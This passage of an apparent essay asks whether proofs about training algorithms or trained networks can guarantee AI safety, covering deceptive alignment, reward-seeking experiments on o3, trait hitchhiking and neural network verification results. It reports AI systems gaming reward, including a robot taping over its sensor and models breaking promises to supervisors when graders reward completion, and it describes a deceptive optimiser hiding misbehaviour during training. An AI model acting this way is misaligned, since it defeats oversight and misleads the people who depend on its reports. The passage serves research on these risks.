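| Sensor uncovered | Cover the sensor | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | Covered |
| Sensor uncovered | Do nothing | 0 | Uncovered |
| Sensor covered | Do nothing | 10 | Covered |

A robot that always cleans gets 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.9² × 9 + …, which is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Once the sensor is covered, doing nothing is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Covering the sensor at the start is therefore worth 9.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 99.5.

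One more sweep, applied to the values 99.5 (uncovered) and 100 (covered), confirms that 99.5 is optimal. In the uncovered state, cleaning once gives 9 + 0.9 × 99.5 = 98.55, doing nothing gives 89.55, and covering the sensor gives 99.5, so the maximum is still 99.5. The covered state again gives 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. The sweep changes neither value, and only the optimal values stay unchanged.

If value iteration starts from zero, then after k sweeps the value is 99.5 − 100 × 0.9ᵏ for the uncovered state and 100 − 100 × 0.9ᵏ for the covered one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the planner stops when the change between sweeps is less than about 0.0056. This happens after 73 sweeps, when the uncovered state's value is about 99.45, and the planner returns the policy of covering the sensor.

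The correctness theorem guarantees this outcome. A policy of always cleaning scores 9.5 points below the optimum, so a planner proved to be within 0.1 of the optimum can't return it, though an unverified planner with a bug might.

Covering the sensor with tape earns 100 points minus a penalty, and cleaning earns 90, so the planner covers the sensor whenever the penalty is less than 10 points. The company could raise the penalty or delete the action from the table, but only if somebody had thought of the tape beforehand. As with the cobra bounty, the error is in the objective, and no theorem about the planner can reveal it.

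### Whether the run took place as claimed

These theorems describe what an algorithm does if someone runs it, but a customer or regulator may also want evidence that a developer did run it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers log the order of the training data and save the network's parameters at intervals. A verifier then repeats the training steps in some of the intervals and checks that the parameters come out nearly the same. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training the model, although other researchers later found ways to forge one with less. Spot checks can also miss a false interval. If one interval in 10,000 is false, a verifier who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Cryptographers have since developed proofs of training that cover every step and that a verifier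 can check without repeating the work or seeing the data, but producing them takes so much computation that they are practical only for fairly small models. Neither approach checks whether the data and the objective were any good, so a developer who trains a model on poisoned data and logs every step honestly still has a valid proof of learning.

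## Whether a correct training algorithm produces a safe model

The argument's second premise is that if the optimiser is correct, the model it trains is too. Convergence theorems are about the loss, which depends only on what the model does in the training cases. Two models that behave identically in those cases have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere, so the developer can't use a theorem about the loss to determine which of them the algorithm will return.

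### Two policies with the same score

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a coin within ten moves. In every training level the coin is on square 10. One policy moves towards the coin, and another always moves right. Both reach the coin in five moves during training and earn the maximum reward, so an algorithm that provably returns a highest-scoring policy could return either. If the coin is later on square 0, the coin-seeking policy still reaches it in five moves, but the move-right policy goes to square 10 and earns nothing.

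A 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a very similar result in a video game. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

An enormous number of models usually share the same training score. Suppose a classifier answers yes or no to 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and it is trained on a million of them and gets every one right. There are 2^48,576 possible ways to answer the remaining 48,576 inputs, a number with more than 14,600 digits, and all of these classifiers have a perfect training score.

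The weakness of this counting argument is that training doesn't pick at random among the models with low loss. Gradient descent reaches some of them much more readily than others, and those often work on new cases too. A theorem that described this tendency precisely enough might rule out the move-right policy. But it would have to show which of many models with equally low loss the algorithm returns, and convergence theorems don't do that. The tendency also doesn't always lead to the model the developer wanted, as the coin experiment shows.

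Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, analyse the problem with an economic model. A principal, such as an AI developer, trains an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's by some bias, which can vary from state to state. The principal can train the agent only in some states, and in those the agent does what the training prescribed. In all other states it does what is best according to its updated bias. The agent chooses this updated bias to minimise a weighted average of its loss under the old bias and its loss under the updated one.

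If the agent's bias must be the same in every state, correcting it in one state changes the agent's behaviour in the others too, and a principal can exploit this by over-correcting in the trained states. This benefit disappears if any bias function is possible. The agent can then change its bias in the trained states, where this reduces its loss, and keep the old bias everywhere else, where a change would only add to its loss. How far training generalises therefore depends on which biases are possible, and a proof that the training algorithm works doesn't establish that.

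### Inner optimisers

A move-right agent is merely useless when the coin is elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how the same gap could produce a model that competently pursues something its developers never wanted. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it runs a search itself and explicitly represents the objective. An image classifier generally doesn't meet this definition, even though training has optimised it for low error. A trained network that does is called a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser.

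Their argument has five steps.

1. The training algorithm searches over parameter settings, and some settings make the network run a search of its own.
2. On some tasks, networks that search score better than networks that don't, so training may well return one.
3. The inner search has its own objective. Training can't compare this objective with the developer's, because it selects only on how the network behaves in the training cases.
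4. Many inner objectives lead to the same behaviour in those cases. Training may therefore produce an objective that merely coincided with the intended one.
5. In new circumstances the two objectives diverge. The network may still be good at searching, and it then uses that ability in pursuit of the wrong objective.

The usual analogy is with evolution. The essay *Optimisation* notes that evolution maximises genetic fitness but humans don't. Evolution selected drives that worked in the ancestral environment, and people with those drives now use contraceptives and eat enough ice cream to get heart disease.

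Hubinger and colleagues think a network is more likely to contain an inner optimiser when the environment is so varied that no network could store a good response to every situation, because a network that works out responses as needed then generalises better. A training algorithm that favours compact solutions also makes an inner optimiser more likely, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. The network has to be large enough to hold the procedure, and training has to be able to reach it through small changes. Penalising running time makes inner optimisers less likely because search is slow. Building a search into the system outside the network, as the designers of game-playing programs often do, also makes them less likely, because the network then gains less by learning its own.

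The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimiser behaves well during training so that training does not change its objective. This requires an objective that extends beyond the current training step, some model of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. A deceptive model can match the training score of an honest one, so a training algorithm that is better only at raising that score would not separate them.

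#### Do trained networks contain a search?

Many researchers doubt step 2. A trained network might be a vast collection of habits that work in particular contexts, without searching or representing an objective. Citing the researcher Alex Turner, Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. A transformer, the standard design for language models, also does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which limits any search it can do in one pass, though it can get round this by writing out a long chain of reasoning.

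The best direct evidence comes from games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela with its external search switched off. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with that activity also changed the move the network chose. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but much weaker evidence that it compares many alternatives against an objective. Looking ahead also helps more in chess than in most tasks.

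Another doubt about step 5 is that a network in unfamiliar circumstances might simply perform badly, which is usually less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) covers more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and evaluates behaviour in more than 250 environments outside the training distribution. It reports that reinforcement learning agents often show unintended goal-directed behaviour in these environments. So the failure in step 5 occurs at least in small agents, whether or not those agents contain a search.

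The move-right policy needs no search or inner objective, yet it shows that the correctness of a training algorithm doesn't carry over to the model it produces. The objections therefore support the second premise less than they might seem to. Whether a network contains an inner optimiser matters more for how much damage the failure could do.

### Experiments on reward-seeking

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores the outputs, for instance by running tests on the model's code. A model can do equally well in this training by doing what its users and developers want or by doing whatever it expects the grader to score highly. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, call the second policy reward-seeking. The two policies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.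 Telling the model that the grader rewards something different is a poor test of which policy it follows, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it expects to look good.

The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader before the test. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the documents for the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then did coding tasks. If R₁ is the share of solutions with comprehensions from the copy whose grader supposedly likes them, and R₂ is the share from the other copy, the measure is

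ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to say that the grader's preferences conflict with somebody else's, because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. This happened in preliminary experiments, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started to write comprehensions.

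To check the measure, the team applied it to three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The team's explanation is that the original model already leaned that way and that the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it means changes in the measure are more trustworthy than its absolute level.

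The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the lean towards the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the lean towards one or the other changed much less. The growth in the lean towards the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

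A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its assignment. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
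| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

Of two copies taken from the same late checkpoint, one broke its promise 9% of the time and the other nearly 90% of the time. The honest behaviour depended largely on what the model had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the first copy might miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The team also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5 the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

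*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

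Even a clear positive result leaves the model's objective uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and pose different risks. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other objective, and the two might behave very differently once the grader is gone.

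### How training spreads traits

If theorems about the loss leave the model's behaviour open, a theory of which behaviours training selects might fill the gap. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result, and with enough variety, reward-seeking dominates even if it was very rare at the start. This is because training strengthens an environment-specific habit only when that environment comes up, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can earn reward in all of them. The result depends on practice in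 one environment carrying over to the others.

Training with the coin in many places eliminates the move-right policy. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well wherever the coin is, so adding more environments doesn't penalise it. This is a slight problem for the second premise.

Training can also spread traits that earn nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let s be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest. In this simple case the share of answers with the trait changes by

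Cov(w, s) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher w.

For example, suppose that a grader rewards correct answers and ignores flattery, and that each update doubles the weight of correct answers. At the start, flattering answers happen to be correct more often than other answers.

| Answer | Share before | Factor w | Share after one update |
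|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 2 | 26.7% |
| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 1 | 13.3% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 1 | 20% |

The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 53.3%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average factor of 1.5 is about 0.033. After many updates, almost every answer is correct and 60% of them are flattering. A theorem that training converges to the maximum reward would be true here, but the final share of flattering answers depends entirely on where the model started.

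*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests the equation on a small policy whose answers can all be listed. The reward stayed the same in every run, and only the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with answer quality varied. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation matched these changes very closely.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related idea to full training runs. Its replicator equation, from population genetics, combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant and measurements taken only at the start, the equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour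 would spread or die out under different reward functions.

Developers could use such forecasts to change a reward function before an expensive run. But a correlation of 0.79 leaves over a third of the variance unexplained, and a proof would have to cover every run. The method also needs somebody to name and measure the behaviour beforehand, so it can't forecast misbehaviour that nobody has thought of or that the measurements miss.

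### Generalisation bounds

The theorem about decision stumps limits a learned model's errors on new cases. Statisticians have similar theorems for far more flexible models, among them the PAC-Bayes bounds. Before looking at the data, the statistician chooses a probability distribution P over models. Training then produces another distribution Q, for instance a trained network with a little random noise in its parameters. Suppose the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, and the n training cases are independent draws from one distribution D. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

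L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

L̂(Q) is the average loss on the training cases, and L(Q) is the expected loss on a new case from D. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from P. The further Q has moved, the more scope training had to fit the training cases by luck, and the weaker the guarantee.

With a million training cases, a divergence of 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.071. A classifier with no training errors would have an expected error of at most 7.1% on new cases, with 99% confidence. Bounds for real networks are often loose. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 16% for a small network that read handwritten digits and had an error of about 3% on test images. This was still an achievement, because most earlier bounds for networks exceeded 100%.

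A generalisation bound, unlike a convergence theorem, is about the trained model, and a proof assistant could check its proof. But it bounds only the average error. A model with an expected error of 0.1% could still fail every time on a kind of request that makes up a thousandth of the distribution. Such failures hardly matter in a spelling checker, but that rare kind of request might be the only one that matters when the model is an agent with access to a power grid.

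The assumption about D is even more restrictive. In the corridor, D always puts the coin on square 10, so the move-right policy has an expected loss of zero and satisfies the best possible bound. The theorem doesn't apply to a level with the coin on square 0, to requests from an attacker who looks for inputs on which the model fails, or to situations that the model's own actions bring about. A deceptive inner optimiser that could recognise when training had ended could limit its misbehaviour to cases that have zero probability under D.

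The bound can be extended to new distributions. If the new cases come from D′, and the probability of any event under D′ differs from its probability under D by at most t, then the expected loss rises by at most t. This helps if the developer can show that t is small. When the coin moves from square 10 to square 0, t is 1, so the bound allows any loss.

### Architectures with known steps

Some researchers have tried to design networks whose internal computation is understandable from the start. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yaodong Yu and colleagues, 2023) derives CRATE, a transformer-like network whose layers each take approximate optimisation steps on a known objective. If that works, the network contains an optimiser whose objective engineers specified, which is nearly the opposite of the inner optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues feared.

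The network represents an image as a set of vectors Z, one for each patch. The layers aim to increase

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀.

R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to describe all the vectors together, so a high value means they are well spread out. Rᶜ(Z) is the number needed after projecting them onto a few simpler subspaces, and it is low if each subspace captures a compact pattern. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and λ sets the weight of this count. Each layer first takes an approximate gradient step that lowers Rᶜ, and this step closely resembles the attention operation in an ordinary transformer. The layer then takes one step of a standard algorithm that sets many of the entries to zero.

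On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, a CRATE network with about 23 million parameters reached 70.8% accuracy, against 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. Yu and colleagues also found that compression and sparsity generally improved from layer to layer in the trained networks, as the derivation predicts. Jinrui Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, changed the step that produces zeros and trained larger versions on more data, reaching 85.1%. In the same year, Yunzhe Hu and colleagues found that the sparse rate reduction objective was a better predictor than several older measures of how well variants of the network generalised. These experimental findings about image classifiers don't prove that a trained network behaves safely.

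The larger difficulty is that the derivation fixes only the form of each step. Ordinary gradient descent on a training loss learns the subspaces that a layer compresses towards and the patterns it uses to make the vectors sparse. The layers would perform the prescribed steps with almost any other subspaces too. The layer objective measures how compactly the network represents its input, and a compact representation of the corridor is equally useful for finding the coin and for running past it. A final layer then turns the representation into a move, and if the coin was on square 10 in every training level, that layer may have learned to move right.

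## What can be proved about a trained network

A proof about the training algorithm doesn't establish how the trained model will behave, but the second premise also allows for verifying the model itself. This is easy in the corridor, where the coin can be on any of the ten squares where the agent doesn't start. Ten successful runs, one for each position, prove that the coin-seeking policy always succeeds.

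Most networks have far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a verifier has to analyse a whole region of inputs at once. If f is the function the network computes, the usual specification consists of an input region X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and requires f(x) to be in Y for every x in X.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so it meets the specification that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. But a verifier has only the weights to work from.

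The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

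Splitting the region on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again between 0 and 1. So y is at most 1 over the whole region, and it equals 1 at both ends.

Splitting can quickly increase the number of cases to check. For example, a network with n inputs, each between −1 and 1, can compute |x₁| + … + |xₙ| using two neurons per input. Its true maximum output is n, but the interval bound is 2n. Fixing the sign of one input lowers the bound by 1, so the bound reaches n only when every sign is fixed, which takes 2ⁿ cases. That is 1,024 cases for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty.

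In any ReLU network, each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with its output equal to its input. Once a verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods find its exact maximum. But k undecided neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, so each extra neuron can double the work. In practice, many combinations are impossible, and many neurons are stable, meaning their input keeps the same sign throughout the region of inputs being checked. Smaller regions have more stable neurons, which is one reason most published proofs concern small regions.

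### Exact solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so its designers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property engineers want is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

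In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove such properties exactly. It treats the network as a set of linear equations with one extra condition per neuron, that the output must be the ReLU of the input. Reluplex starts by ignoring these conditions, repairs violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. This avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off cases. Even so, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

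Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it. "NP-complete" means that a fast method for finding violations in every network would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

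The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The expression

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided that the variables are exactly 0 or 1. To enforce this, the network also computes, for each variable x,

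x − 2·ReLU(x − ½),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms, none of which is ever negative. It is 0 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a proof that the output is always positive is a proof that the puzzle has none.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

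### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Interval propagation loses track of the fact that both neurons in the small network depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps this information by holding each neuron between two linear functions. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper function is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The sum of these is exactly 1, because x cancels, and this proves the specification without a split. For the network with n inputs, the method gives n immediately and avoids all 2ⁿ cases.

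The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. The function y = x − 2·ReLU(x − ½) from the puzzle network has a peak of ½ for x between 0 and 1. Its linear upper bound is x − 2α(x − ½). This is x when α = 0 and 1 − x when α = 1, and both can be as large as 1. When α = ½, the bound is exactly ½ for every x. Verifiers search for good values of α by following gradients, much as a training algorithm does. Nobody has to prove that this optimiser works, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound and a poor choice only makes it looser.

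Linear bounds are not always enough. The network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(2x) − ½·ReLU(−2x)

outputs 0 for every x, but the best linear bound for x between −1 and 1 is 1. If the verifier splits on the sign of x, every neuron becomes stable and the bound is exactly 0 in both halves.

Branch and bound combines the two methods:

1. Search for an input that violates the property, and stop if there is one.
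2. Compute linear bounds for the region. If they prove the property there, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either on the range of an input or on whether some undecided neuron is on or off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part until no parts remain or time runs out.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way on a GPU. The β in its name stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, which bring each branch's assumptions, such as "this neuron is on", into the linear bounds. The verifier also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states.

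### Results from the verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in July 2026, against 12 other tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. On the regular benchmarks it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

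Many of the problems concern local robustness. Given an image that the network classifies correctly, the verifier must prove that the answer stays the same for every image whose colour values all differ from the original's by at most ε. These are some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a set of rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
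| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Valid in every state within bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Appropriate scores in given encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
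| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Class unchanged when selected pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Results on ACAS Xu show how much the tools have improved. Three verifiers solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many problems took a couple of seconds. A quarter of the properties were false.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,900 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 problems and only 61.5% of the transformer problems. Some of the VGG16 problems change just one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are hard because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products badly. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had already simplified the networks to two or three layers, and these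 classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In that benchmark, ε was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

These percentages do not estimate how often verification works on ordinary images. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple verifier could handle and images on which an attack could fool the network, which leaves the hard cases in between.

#### Mistakes by the verifiers

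One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot establish that, because nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200 and a program that always answered "the property holds" would have scored the same. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. A new tool called Agate had 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. To catch unsound verifiers, the competition includes SoundnessBench, a set of networks in which the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT lost points on eight of its 60 problems.

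The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 of the regular problems and had no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. But the competition only tested Vibecheck, and nobody has proved it sound.

Certificates would help for network verifiers as they do for solvers, if the verifier logged each branch it tried and the bound that closed it. TorchLean already checks certificates for some kinds of bound inside Lean, and the competition's organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Such a proof might still assume exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones.

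### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

α,β-CROWN needs no idea of what a network is doing. People who do have an idea can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, which algorithm it has learned. The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

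If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is long and doesn't explain how the network works. Interpretability research suggests that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A shorter proof can use this explanation. The first step is to calculate, for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, how much more attention the network pays to the larger. The second is to check that copying gives the right answer when the difference in attention is at least that large.

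This saving weakens the guarantee. The short proof takes the worst case at each step separately, and these worst cases may never occur together in one list, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network really has. Interval propagation gave 2 instead of 1 for the same reason. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

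In a follow-up from the same year, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of these networks had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound on accuracy. This makes compact proofs a good test of whether an explanation is complete.

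A threefold saving on 14,400 inputs has no practical value in itself. The hope is that the saving grows with the size of the problem, since the number of possible inputs rises exponentially with their length. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is that every explanation leaves some parameters unexplained. A proof has to assume the worst case for those parameters, and the resulting uncertainty compounds from layer to layer. If each layer can double the uncertainty, 30 layers can multiply it by about a billion.

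Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a mechanism found on one input persists on nearby inputs. They tighten their bounds using the fact that the attention weights a transformer assigns to words always add up to 1. For example, suppose the bounds on three words' weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so a verifier can't prove that the first word gets the most attention. But the three minimums add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which proves that the first word does get the most attention.

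Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two attention heads in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier interpretability research had assigned both heads the same role, detecting a repeated name. Using 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to certify that very small changes to the input would not change each head's main target. They could do this for all 60 sentences with one head, but for only one sentence with the other.

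### Attempts on language models

Verification of language models is at an early stage. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. It identifies scaling to large and complex models as a persistent gap and lists language models among the subjects for future research.

Zhang and colleagues went beyond attention heads and certified GPT-2's predictions of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The specification requires the most likely next token to stay the same when every number in every embedding changes by at most 0.002. They certified this for 45 of 50 samples when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens as alternatives, and for 20 of 50 when they considered all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

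The guarantee covers one prompt and nearby points, none of which is another prompt that a user could type. A change of 0.002 is only about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so replacing even one word takes the input outside the region. The calculation for the whole network also uses a sampled estimate of one error term, doubled for safety, where a strict proof would need a bound. Attacks on 50 GPT-2 inputs at three sizes of change found no false certificates, but such tests can't prove that there are none.

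Verification time rises steeply with network size. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, certifying attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per sample and succeeded in 41% of cases. Attacks had failed in 91% of cases, so the share that is actually robust could be more than twice the certified share.

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2.5, one of the models in the experiments on reward-seeking, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. It is more than ten million times as large as the vision transformers in the competition. Better software will probably narrow this gap, as it did for ACAS Xu, but so far deployed models have grown faster than the models anyone can verify.

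*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues for matching types of transformer with well-understood models of computation, such as automata, which are simple machines that move between states as they read input. Researchers could then use existing theorems about those machines to predict what a given design can and can't do, without propagating bounds through billions of parameters. Such results describe an architecture, though, and two models with the same architecture may behave very differently after training.

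### Properties that nobody can yet state

Even if a verifier could settle any specification for a network of any size, a developer would still have to write the specification. For ACAS Xu, X is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and Y is a comparison of five scores. For an image classifier, X is a set of almost identical images. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that real disturbances such as rain and fog don't fit this description of X. It adds that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical expression.

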